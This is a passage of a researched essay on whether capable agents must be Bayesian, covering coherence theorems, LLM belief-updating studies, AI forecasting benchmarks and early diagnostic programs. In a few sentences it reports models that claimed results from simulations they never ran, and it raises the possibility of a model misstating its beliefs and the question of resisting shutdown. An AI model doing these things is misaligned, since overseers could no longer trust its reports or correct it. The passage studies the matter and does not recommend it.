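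For example, suppose a country has an alarm that sounds 80% of the time if an attack is coming and 20% of the time if not. Failing to mobilise before an attack carries a loss of 1 unit, and so does mobilising when no attack is coming.

| Policy | Average cost if attack is coming | Average cost if not | Best for a prior of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always mobilise | 0 | 1 | Over 80% |
| Mobilise only if the alarm sounds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% to 80% |
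| Never mobilise | 1 | 0 | Under 20% |
| Mobilise only if the alarm is silent | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

Only the perverse last policy is dominated, and no prior makes it best. A general who follows the alarm acts like a Bayesian, whether or not he knows any probability theory.

Demski, in *Complete Class*, regards this theorem as the best justification for Bayesian decision theory. It has the advantage of deriving probabilities instead of assuming them. But a policy can be undominated and still be terrible. A country that ignores its alarm and never mobilises looks like a Bayesian with a low prior on attack, and it will suffer if attacks are common.

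### Expecting to be more accurate

In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued for Bayesian conditioning without appealing to bets. In their setup, an agent wants its future probabilities to be accurate and chooses in advance how it will respond to each piece of evidence it might get. They proved that conditioning has the best expected accuracy of any plan, as judged by the agent's present probabilities. This holds for the Brier score and for any other score that gives the agent no reason to misstate its beliefs.

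Suppose an agent thinks an attack is 50% likely and believes that the alarm is right 80% of the time. Conditioning would move its estimate to 80% if the alarm sounds and 20% if it doesn't, giving an expected Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). If the agent planned to overreact by moving to 95% or 5%, or to underreact by moving to 65% or 35%, it would expect a score of 0.1825. If it planned to ignore the alarm, it would expect 0.25.

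These are the agent's own expectations, and they can be wrong. If the alarm is right only 65% of the time, an agent that conditions on the mistaken 80% figure scores 0.25, no better than one that ignores the alarm, while the agent that underreacts scores about 0.23. The theorem also applies only to an agent that can list its possible evidence in advance and can reason without using time or computation.

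### From theorems to predictions about AI

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, connected these results, which are not about machines, to AI. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone counteracts them. One is for systems that improve themselves to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and act roughly like the rational agents of economics.

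Omohundro gives the example, which Yudkowsky repeats, of a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time in taxis. A system able to rewrite itself would presumably detect the waste and remove the circular preferences that cause it.

Omohundro's prediction goes beyond the theorems because it is about how the machine works internally. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that even if an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is exploitable, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. It might instead avoid the people who exploit it, or fix one exploitable behaviour and leave the rest.

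Yudkowsky more modestly predicts that the choices of an agent far more capable than people should look coherent to them. If people could see that its choices were incoherent, they could describe a strategy that would get it more of what it wants, and such an agent would not leave those improvements for them to find. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so the agent may still be incoherent in ways too subtle for people to notice.

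This version depends heavily on the observer knowing what the agent wants. Thornley, a philosopher who criticises these arguments, gives the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it enjoys making that sequence of trades. An observer who may attribute any goal to the agent can make any behaviour look coherent, and then the prediction rules nothing out.

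Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that these arguments describe a pressure on AI systems rather than a guarantee about them. That seems the most defensible reading, but how strong the pressure is remains an empirical question.

### Does an incoherent agent have to lose?

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no one has proved the theorem the predictions need, which is that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. Savage's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do show sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

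Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley thinks a sensible agent could have incomplete preferences. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

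Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to leave it open to exploitation. It could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, since it doesn't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But it can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and a dollar, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. This policy never makes it act against its preferences.

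The same gap can appear in an agent's beliefs. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if there is an attack and another pays $1 if there isn't. The agent will buy either ticket for 40 cents or less and sell either for 60 cents or more. Anyone who sells it both tickets gets at most 80 cents and must pay out $1. Anyone who buys both from it pays at least $1.20 to receive $1. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this agent, although its choices fit a range of probabilities, as in imprecise probability, instead of a single one. Thornley's objection therefore weakens the case for exact probabilities as well as the case for utility functions.

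Many readers replied, and some of the dispute was about words. One pointed out that every theorem has assumptions, and proved a small theorem of his own. An agent's preferences contain no cycles if it puts a price on switching between any two situations and nobody can profit by taking it through a series of switches that ends where it began. Thornley accepted the proof, but an agent without cyclic preferences doesn't have to maximise expected utility. The theorem also assumes complete preferences, as the reader had noted, because the agent has a price for every switch.

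Another reply objected to the protective policy. Suppose the agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. If someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of X, it should obviously accept, but the policy forbids accepting. Thornley agreed and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new between the two choices.

A third reader argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a good memory would eventually act as if its preferences were complete, because each arbitrary choice constrains later ones. Thornley thought this was a good point and was still working out an answer. The argument is more useful for describing an agent that has already made thousands of choices than for predicting how it will handle a choice it has never faced, such as whether to resist being switched off.

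Thornley is right about the theorems, but whether real systems will have incomplete preferences is a separate question. One critic challenged him to describe a powerful, useful system with such preferences that doesn't seem foolish. Other readers suggested a system that copies human values, including the gaps in them, and a system trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Both are plausible, though nobody in the exchange showed that such a system's preferences would stay incomplete as it became more capable.

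### An ideal of a different kind

An agent could avoid every dominated strategy and still reason in a way that has little to do with Bayes. Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that studying the Bayesian ideal is the wrong way to learn about reasoning. He compares that ideal to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine consisting of a gigantic lookup table. If the table held the best action for every possible input over the next million years, Blockhead would behave like a superintelligence without thinking, so nobody would study it to understand how thinking works.

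Ngo believes an ideal Bayesian is similar. The usual example is a Solomonoff inductor, an imaginary reasoner that considers every possible computer program, gives shorter programs higher priors, and conditions on what it observes by discarding the programs that don't fit. Because it already considers every universe a program could describe, it never has to choose which hypotheses deserve attention or notice that it has been asking the wrong question.

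Ngo also invents a literal-minded character who tries to become more like this ideal. She decides to ignore old evidence, consider every way an evil demon might be deceiving her, and calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible. Each time, her Bayesian friend tells her to use common sense. Ngo concludes that the friend's guidance comes mostly from common sense. He thinks that using base rates and updating often is good advice, but that it doesn't need to be justified by the ideal of an infinite reasoner.

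Critics replied that science is full of useful idealized limits. Thermodynamics treats systems as having infinitely many particles, and computer scientists judge algorithms by how their running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. One critic compared the Solomonoff inductor to the Carnot engine, an ideal engine whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. A car's designer should know the Carnot equations, even though they don't make the car more efficient by themselves. Ngo answered that it was not obvious in advance that such limits would work so well, and that somebody has to check each new one.

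The Carnot comparison supports using the Bayesian ideal as a standard for checking results. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can't turn more than 50% of its heat into work, so an inventor who reports 60% has made a mistake. Likewise, measuring how far the British analysts were from the right answer about the four tribes required calculating that answer by Bayes' theorem. But just as the Carnot limit doesn't show how to build a piston, the calculation didn't show how the analysts were thinking.

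A programmer who commented on Ngo's essay described using the Bayesian ideal to find a fault while working on a company's spelling checker. He realised that its tangled code was combining a prior with evidence, and that two exponents in the formula differed for no reason he could see. He traced the difference to a flawed evaluation, in which some of the test data had also been in the training data. Fixing the evaluation improved the program, although the exponents that worked best still weren't those of the textbook formula. He found the fault by comparing the code with Bayes' theorem, but any careful engineer would have recognised it as a fault.

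In a later essay, *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo adds that scientists spend most of their time building models, and Bayes' theorem doesn't explain how to build them. One "bit" of evidence rules out half the possibilities, so 30 bits would single out one in a billion. If every physics doctorate had supplied even one usable bit on how to unify quantum theory with gravity, physicists would have unified them long ago. A defender of Bayesianism replied that it lets people build whatever models they like and then helps to judge them. Both can be right, in which case an AI system could owe most of its ability to something outside Bayes' theorem.

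### Reasoners that run out of time

All the theorems assume that thinking uses no resources. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* mainly objects to this assumption, since processing information takes time, energy and memory. An agent should not spend a dollar on computing to find the plan that costs it 12 cents. Exact inference is infeasible in some large networks, so even a very capable agent will have to leave many inconsistencies in place.

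One reply is to treat thinking as an action and have the agent maximise expected utility, taking into account the resources that thinking uses. A commenter on Thornley's post followed a rough version of this in his twenties, flipping a coin whenever a decision seemed to matter less than the effort of making it. But deciding how long to think also takes thought, so at some point the agent has to stop without calculating whether it should. Omohundro discussed the effects of limited computing power in later work, and Yudkowsky's prediction already allows for them because it covers only incoherence that people can see.

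More computing power doesn't necessarily remove the problem. A more capable agent can check its beliefs more thoroughly, but it will also have more beliefs to check and take on harder questions.

The difficulty is clearest in mathematics. Suppose someone asks whether a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the digit is too far along to compute in the time available. A sensible person would say there is a 10% chance, but a fully coherent agent must say 0% or 100%, because the answer follows from the definition of pi.

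Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 as a standard for such reasoners. The reasoner sets prices on mathematical claims, as a market would, while a separate process slowly proves some of them true or false. The reasoner meets the standard if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

This standard is a weaker version of the Dutch book test. On a given day the reasoner's prices for a claim and its opposite might add up to 105%, and a trader could sell it both and keep the difference. But if the reasoner kept making that mistake, a simple program could profit from it forever, so it has to stop eventually. Similarly, if no fast program can find a pattern in a long series of digits of pi, the reasoner's prices for a 7 have to settle near 10%. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer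 program can meet the standard, though theirs is far too slow to use.

A logical inductor changes its probabilities as it thinks, without new evidence about the world, so it isn't following Bayes' theorem in the usual sense. Its probabilities become coherent in the limit, but Ngo notes that they aren't guaranteed to be coherent after any finite amount of thought. He doesn't think it matters much whether people call this a variant of Bayesianism or an alternative to it.

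The difference matters more for predictions about AI. If logical induction is the better model, a capable agent should be nearly coherent on the kinds of questions it has worked on for a long time, but may be quite incoherent on new ones. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes.

### What human practice adds

A commenter on Ngo's first essay, who had spent ten years as a data journalist, wrote that explicit Bayesian calculation is very rarely useful for working out what is true, even when the stakes are high. He took this as evidence that Bayesianism can't be the basis of a general theory of rational action.

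His experience fits the evidence from intelligence, journalism and evaluation, but that evidence shows only that skilled people can reach good conclusions without the formula. Competence therefore doesn't require explicit calculation, at least up to the human level. Their behaviour may still fit Bayes' theorem closely. The best tournament forecasters seldom calculated, and forecasters who revised in small steps came very close to the Bayesian benchmark for how much their probabilities should move.

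Human practice also shows how weak the pressure towards coherence can be. The analysts whose probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100% could have lost money to a bettor, but nobody was betting against them. On the exchange Betfair, where mistakes do cost money, prices came closer to the Bayesian benchmark than the forecasts of the tournament's volunteers did. Pressure towards coherence could explain this, but so could errors cancelling out in the market. An AI system may likewise become coherent where its training penalises incoherence and stay incoherent elsewhere.

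People may avoid calculating because a table with a thousand rows is tedious or because they worry that their manager will score their forecasts. These reasons don't apply to a program, but a faster computer doesn't supply unknown likelihoods or a missing explanation.

Whether capable agents must be Bayesian depends on whether the word describes their beliefs and choices or the steps that produce them. The theorems concern only beliefs and choices, so they do not support the prediction that capable agents will use formal updating. Human experience counts against that prediction, though a machine that can do arithmetic easily might calculate more often than people do.

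The case for informal Bayesian habits comes from the forecasting tournaments, where forecasters who used base rates did better. An AI system might learn the same habits because they work, but it could also do well by averaging many sources, as some human forecasters may have done.

The theorems are relevant to whether capable agents will behave *as if* they were Bayesian. But an observer who can choose the agent's goals and prior after watching it can make a country that never mobilises look rational. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, the observer has to state in advance what the agent wants, what it believes and how it interprets the evidence.

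## How AI systems revise their probabilities

Researchers can use existing AI systems to test whether capable agents behave as if they were Bayesian. Most of these tests use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A researcher can give a model some evidence, ask for a probability, then add more evidence and ask again. This can be repeated thousands of times, far more than a panel of human analysts would accept.

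### Imaginary coin tosses

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) was an early test of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Models were given a series of results like coin tosses to continue. A Bayesian can't learn anything about a coin from tosses she has made up. If she expects heads 60% of the time, then after imagining 50 more tosses she should, on average over many attempts, still expect 60%. The test was whether the models' own output had this property, called the martingale property.

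Most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the original data, though GPT-4 failed at some settings. Their predictions drifted over longer continuations. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of coin flips.

A 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues was more favourable. According to He and colleagues, it found that models started with biased expectations about the coin but could follow Bayes' rule after seeing many flips. Both findings can be true, because a model may respond sensibly to real flips and still drift when it responds to flips it generated itself. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems.

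### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to train models to update their probabilities better. In their task, a model recommends flights to a user without being told how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it picks one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. A separate program does the same task using Bayes' theorem, shifting probability towards the preferences that fit the user's choices so far. The researchers trained one copy of a model to imitate this program's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, and another copy on the flights that users wanted.

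Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) replicated the result with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The copy trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the copy trained on the correct answers agreed with it 69% of the time. The untrained model's agreement was close to the 33% expected by chance.

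The comparison is biased toward the first copy, because the program that taught it was also the standard for judging both copies. The first copy's errors are better evidence that it had learned something about uncertainty. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice. For the copy trained on the correct answers, the figures were 48% and 26%.

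A model learns more from the answers of a program that is sometimes wrong than from the right answers, probably because nobody can know in the first round what the user wants. The right answer is then partly luck, while the program's answer is the best guess the evidence allows.

### Comparing a revision with the computed posterior

The most direct test gives a model everything it needs to apply Bayes' theorem and checks its answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses worlds of fictional proteins, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Each world has eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives the prior and a full mathematical description of how each kind of protein behaves in each experiment. It then chooses an experiment, receives the result and outputs new probabilities.

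Filbry and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities, q, and the correct ones, p, by adding up this quantity over all eight kinds:

p × log(p / q)

The total, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and it heavily penalises ruling out something that is still possible. If the correct probabilities are 80% and 20%, a model that assigns 50% and 50% scores 0.19, while one that assigns 99% and 1% scores 0.43.

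Five models each took the test 40 times: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6. When they had to answer immediately, all five ended up giving the true protein, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments. The three newest could also reason in writing before answering, and when they did, their divergence fell close to zero. Gemma 4 31B then did as well as the ideal Bayesian throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

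In a harder version of the task, no exact formula gives the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Models correctly described the simulation they needed, but they could not run code, and some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

When nobody knows the true likelihoods, researchers can ask a model for its own and check whether its posterior follows from them. Filbry and colleagues did this with the game Twenty Questions and found that Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, a 2026 replication of earlier experiments on people, found that GPT-4o and Claude also gave posteriors close to those implied by their own inputs. But in one of its studies,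 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models had called some evidence impossible under one hypothesis. An infinite ratio implies a posterior of 100%, so a model that answers near 100% passes the test even if the ratio was unreasonable.

### One conversation or several

Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the correct answer. Filbry and colleagues asked models about real future events, such as whether a new Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Suppose a model gives this a 30% chance but, in a separate conversation, gives a score of at least 90% only a 25% chance. Any film that scores at least 95% also scores at least 90%, so a bettor could make a Dutch book against the model.

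Across 30 sets of questions like this, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B usually gave incoherent answers that left them open to such bets when each question came in a fresh conversation. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini was incoherent in only three sets and Gemma in one. The models apparently could apply the rules of probability once they could see their earlier answers. An agency that put related questions to a model in separate sessions could therefore get contradictory answers.

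### Predictable revisions

He and colleagues tested the martingale property by checking whether a model's starting probability predicts the direction of its next revision. They fitted a line to many revisions:

change in probability = M × starting probability + constant

For a Bayesian, M should be zero. If M is positive, the model tends to move further towards whatever it already believed. He et al. call this entrenchment. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models on forecasting questions, debates about values, and decisions on academic papers. A separate model estimated the probability expressed in each piece of reasoning.

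When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. On forecasting questions, it averaged 0.037 per step of reasoning, so a model that started at 80% would drift about one percentage point further upwards at each step than one that started at 50%. On questions about values, the difference would be about three points. Set-ups with a higher M had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions.

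*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. Five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose experiments on problems such as protein design. Across seven datasets, the models overreacted to new results, most of all to the first batch.

Measurement error can look like overreaction. If a judge reads a model's 70% as 80%, the next reading will probably be nearer 70%, and the model's estimate will seem to have reversed. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction. Such error would tend to hide entrenchment, so it can't easily explain the earlier result either.

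The two studies' results probably conflict because they tested different situations. In the study by He and colleagues, models reasoned for longer about material they already had, whereas Akke and colleagues kept supplying new data. A model could grow more confident in an opinion without new evidence, then abandon it too readily when new evidence arrives.

### What a model says, computes and does

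All these tests treat a model's stated probability as its belief. Its internal workings and its actions may not match the statement.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict the Bayesian program's beliefs from the flight models' internal activity. This worked for both trained copies, though better for the one trained on the program's guesses. Because a model can hold information without using it, the researchers also overwrote part of the internal activity with a pattern typical of a user who, for example, strongly prefers cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendations changed when they should. The copy trained on the program's guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, and the copy trained on the truth 52%, which is close to chance.

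They also calculated the best flight from the beliefs they had read out of each copy. For the copy trained on the program's guesses, this raised agreement with the program only from 84% to 86%. For the copy trained on the truth, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that copy's beliefs had contained information about the user that it didn't use when choosing flights.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared the probabilities AI models state with the decisions they make. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients, then asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and whether to diagnose it in another. If a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability but diagnoses only one group, and that group turns out to be ill more often, the model's decisions must reflect information that its stated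 probability left out.

In all four medical settings, knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability helped predict the disease, and this was true of every model. It reduced the prediction error by about 15% for Llama and about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning setting. The stronger models' stated probabilities were therefore fairly good summaries of what drove their decisions. But the test can't rule out deliberate deception, since a model could misreport its beliefs and make decisions that fit the false report.

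The experiment-choosing models show a different gap, between their stated reasoning and their choices. According to Akke and colleagues, 92% of the reasoning traces mentioned exploring new options, yet models that expressed more interest in exploring did not choose rarer or more novel candidates. They mostly stayed close to experiments already in the conversation.

### AI forecasters and human experts

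In forecasting, AI systems must answer questions without being given the likelihoods. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries for 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 but did significantly worse than the human experts. Assuming models kept improving at a constant rate, Lu expected them to catch up before May 2027.

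As of December 2026, the best AI systems are roughly level with expert human forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, scoring a tie as zero and a win for the professionals as negative. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although professionals still took the top four individual places.

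Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July about systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair and the institute lists the same caveat. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem, because its professionals are still competing.

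A tie on ForecastBench may also come partly from copying the market. About half its questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters can see the current price or crowd estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters did worse on these questions than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If both mostly follow the market, they will score about the same whatever their own skill.

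### Inside a forecasting agent

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) analyzes one of these systems, Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. The agent stores its belief as a short note containing a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. At each step, the underlying language model reads the question and the history so far, rewrites the note and chooses an action, such as a web search. The result is added to the history, and the cycle repeats for up to ten steps. No formula connects the new probability to the old one. Murphy runs the agent five times on each question and averages the answers.

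In one run, the agent had to forecast whether the site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when it found that President Trump had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label, and it stayed there through several more searches. Then, as it submitted its forecast, it dropped to 28% without finding anything new, reasoning that WorldAtlas used fixed map images that could take years to replace. The site did not display the name in time.

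A reasoner with limited time may sensibly change its mind without new evidence, as the agent did here. But this run's total movement, by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, was about 0.78, roughly three times its initial uncertainty of 0.25. One run is weak evidence, but this one doesn't look like careful Bayesian updating. The other four runs missed the point about fixed images, and the average probability across all five was 57%.

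On 400 past questions, the agent scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Simply using market prices and base rates scored 69.9. Murphy then changed parts of the agent:

| Change | Language model | Questions | Effect on Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the note | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 400 | −3.0 |
| Remove the note | Gemini 3 Flash | 399 | −2.0 |
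| Remove the note | GPT-5.4 | 400 | +0.4, not significant |
| Forget all but the latest note, action and result | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | +2.4, not significant |
| Replace the agent's revisions with Bayes' rule | Gemini 3 Flash, rating the evidence | 80 | −4.7 |

For the last change, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second to get a likelihood ratio, then raised the ratio to a power below 1 to weaken it, because the results overlapped. Ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 8.5 / 3.5, or 2.4. An exponent of 0.35 reduces this to 1.36, which moves a forecast from 50% to 58%.

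This version improved only about a third as much as the ordinary agent did from the same evidence, even though Murphy picked the best exponent after seeing the outcomes. The ratings may explain this shortfall more than the theorem does. When he asked directly for a likelihood ratio, the answers were worse and often pointed the wrong way.

The agent's advantage doesn't come from calculating with Bayes' rule. Keeping a note helped two of the three models, perhaps because it made separate runs agree more closely or led to better searches, but Murphy couldn't tell which. Averaging more runs and showing the agent the market price also helped. Recalibrating the final probabilities did not clearly help Gemini 3.1 Pro. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that everything developers build around a model for forecasting improves forecasts about as much as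 nine months of progress in the models themselves.

Murphy tested the agent on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against using such tests to claim that AI matches experts, because the outcome can leak into the search results. Murphy's filters removed most leaks, and an audit flagged 1.5% of the remaining results. Leakage matters less when he compares versions of his own agent, since they all used the same filters.

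### Where the likelihoods come from

A model can pass the protein test by recognising a Bayesian problem, setting it up correctly and doing the arithmetic, without having to decide which explanations are possible or how probable the evidence is under each. On the WorldAtlas question, it would also have needed to estimate how likely a site was to still be using fixed images if it was going to change its maps within months. Gemini 2.5 Pro could calculate an almost perfect posterior from probabilities that Filbry and colleagues supplied, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash made mediocre forecasts with the same theorem when it had to supply the probabilities itself. The British analysts who judged the four tribes, by contrast, had good numbers but combined them badly.

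A likelihood is a kind of conditional forecast, a judgement of how probable one thing would be if another were true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the challenges that remain now that AI matches top forecasters on ordinary questions. Its example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are hard to score because only one party wins, and nobody sees what would have happened if the other had won. AI systems could therefore become excellent forecasters before anyone knows whether their likelihoods are accurate.

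Accurate forecasts don't prove that an AI system updates as a Bayesian, any more than they do for human forecasters.

### Are more capable models more Bayesian?

More capable models follow Bayes' theorem more closely on problems that supply all the numbers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. In the protein test, the older models did no better than guessing. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein even without written reasoning, but they gave it too much or too little probability. Reasoning removed most of that error. Filbry and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, so differences in size or training data can't explain this improvement.

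The evidence is more mixed on less tidy problems. Yamin and colleagues also ran a version of the martingale test, checking whether the probability of disease a model gave for a patient matched the average it would expect to give after learning one more fact. Most models had much larger mismatches than a simple statistical model trained on real data. None was consistently best, although GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 had done better than Llama at acting consistently with what they said. GPT-5.4 was among the models that overreacted to experimental results.

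Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these may have fewer or different faults. None of these studies applied Augenblick and Rabin's movement test to the agents that now match human experts, so it is unclear whether those agents also revise their forecasts about as well as good human forecasters do.

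## Designing AI decision support

AI systems that forecast about as well as experts could give an analyst a probability within minutes, but this would improve her conclusions only if she used it well. Since the 1970s, hospitals have tried giving doctors probabilities that a program calculates with Bayes' theorem.

### A program for abdominal pain

Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's history and symptoms on a paper form, someone typed them in, and the program calculated the probabilities of seven diagnoses, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) classifies the program as naive Bayes, meaning that it treated the symptoms as independent of one another given the diagnosis. At first it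 ran on a computer weighing 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes per patient.

The Leeds team had almost everything the CIA's analysts lacked. They took the likelihoods from records of earlier patients, surgeons usually discovered the true diagnosis when they operated, and the seven diagnoses covered about 97% of the patients.

In 1971 the team compared the program with doctors on 304 patients, without showing the doctors its answers. The program diagnosed 91.8% of the patients correctly, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6% of cases. The senior doctors mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in 27 cases and the program did so in 6. This error can lead to a needless operation. Eight of the program's 25 failures involved conditions missing from its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, which it could not have diagnosed from any set of symptoms.

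Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes a further test in which the team replaced the recorded frequencies with clinicians' own estimates. The program became significantly less accurate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the same formula where frequencies cannot be counted.

### What happened in other hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a trial of a diagnostic program in eight British centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% of the time afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

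Some of this improvement had little to do with Bayes' theorem. The share of patients who got no diagnosis from the first doctor, which counted as an error, fell from 14% to 2%. In four of the centres, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% among doctors who used only the paper forms, and reached 64.8% among those who used the forms and the computer. Where doctors had the forms, the computer and feedback on how their patients had turned out, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

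Researchers disagree about how much credit the calculation deserves. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, attributed much of the benefit to the forms and some to the feedback, and wanted future work to concentrate on both. Wong and colleagues report that disciplined data collection and other changes in procedure mattered more than the computer's advice. But Adams and colleagues, in their statistical analysis, gave the forms and the computer roughly equal credit, so saying that the calculation added nothing seems too strong.

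That trial mainly compared one period with a later one, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed to the improvement. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) found only one randomised trial of the effect on patients, which included 5,193 people. Doctors without aids identified 28% of true cases, compared with 42–48% in the three groups with aids, but the difference was not statistically significant. The aided doctors admitted fewer patients to hospital but did not clearly prevent more burst appendixes or needless operations.

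The program itself was also less accurate outside the hospital where it was developed. In the eight-centre trial, it was right in 68% of the cases that doctors ran through it, and *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) put its accuracy at 48–59% in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. According to Hasman, moving the program caused trouble because hospitals receive different mixes of patients, which changes the priors, and their doctors use the same terms differently, which changes the likelihoods.

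Accuracy can also fall over time at a single site. At one Scottish centre it dropped from 78% to 55% over 15 years. One of the original researchers recalls that doctors gradually stopped consulting the program about obvious cases, which would lower the figure even if the program hadn't changed. But if the program was right in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, the share of easy cases would have to fall from 70% to about 12% to explain the whole drop. So large a shift seems unlikely, so the program's frequencies had probably gone out of date as well.

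### Why doctors stopped using it

Most doctors in the eight-centre trial liked the program, and 94% of those who answered a survey wanted it to be more widely available. Seven English health districts introduced it in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely after a year. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed the people involved for *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* and found that senior doctors had not supported the program, junior doctors disliked it, and there were too few clerks to help. Liu and colleagues describe another site where doctors used it for 64% of cases at first and later for 10%.

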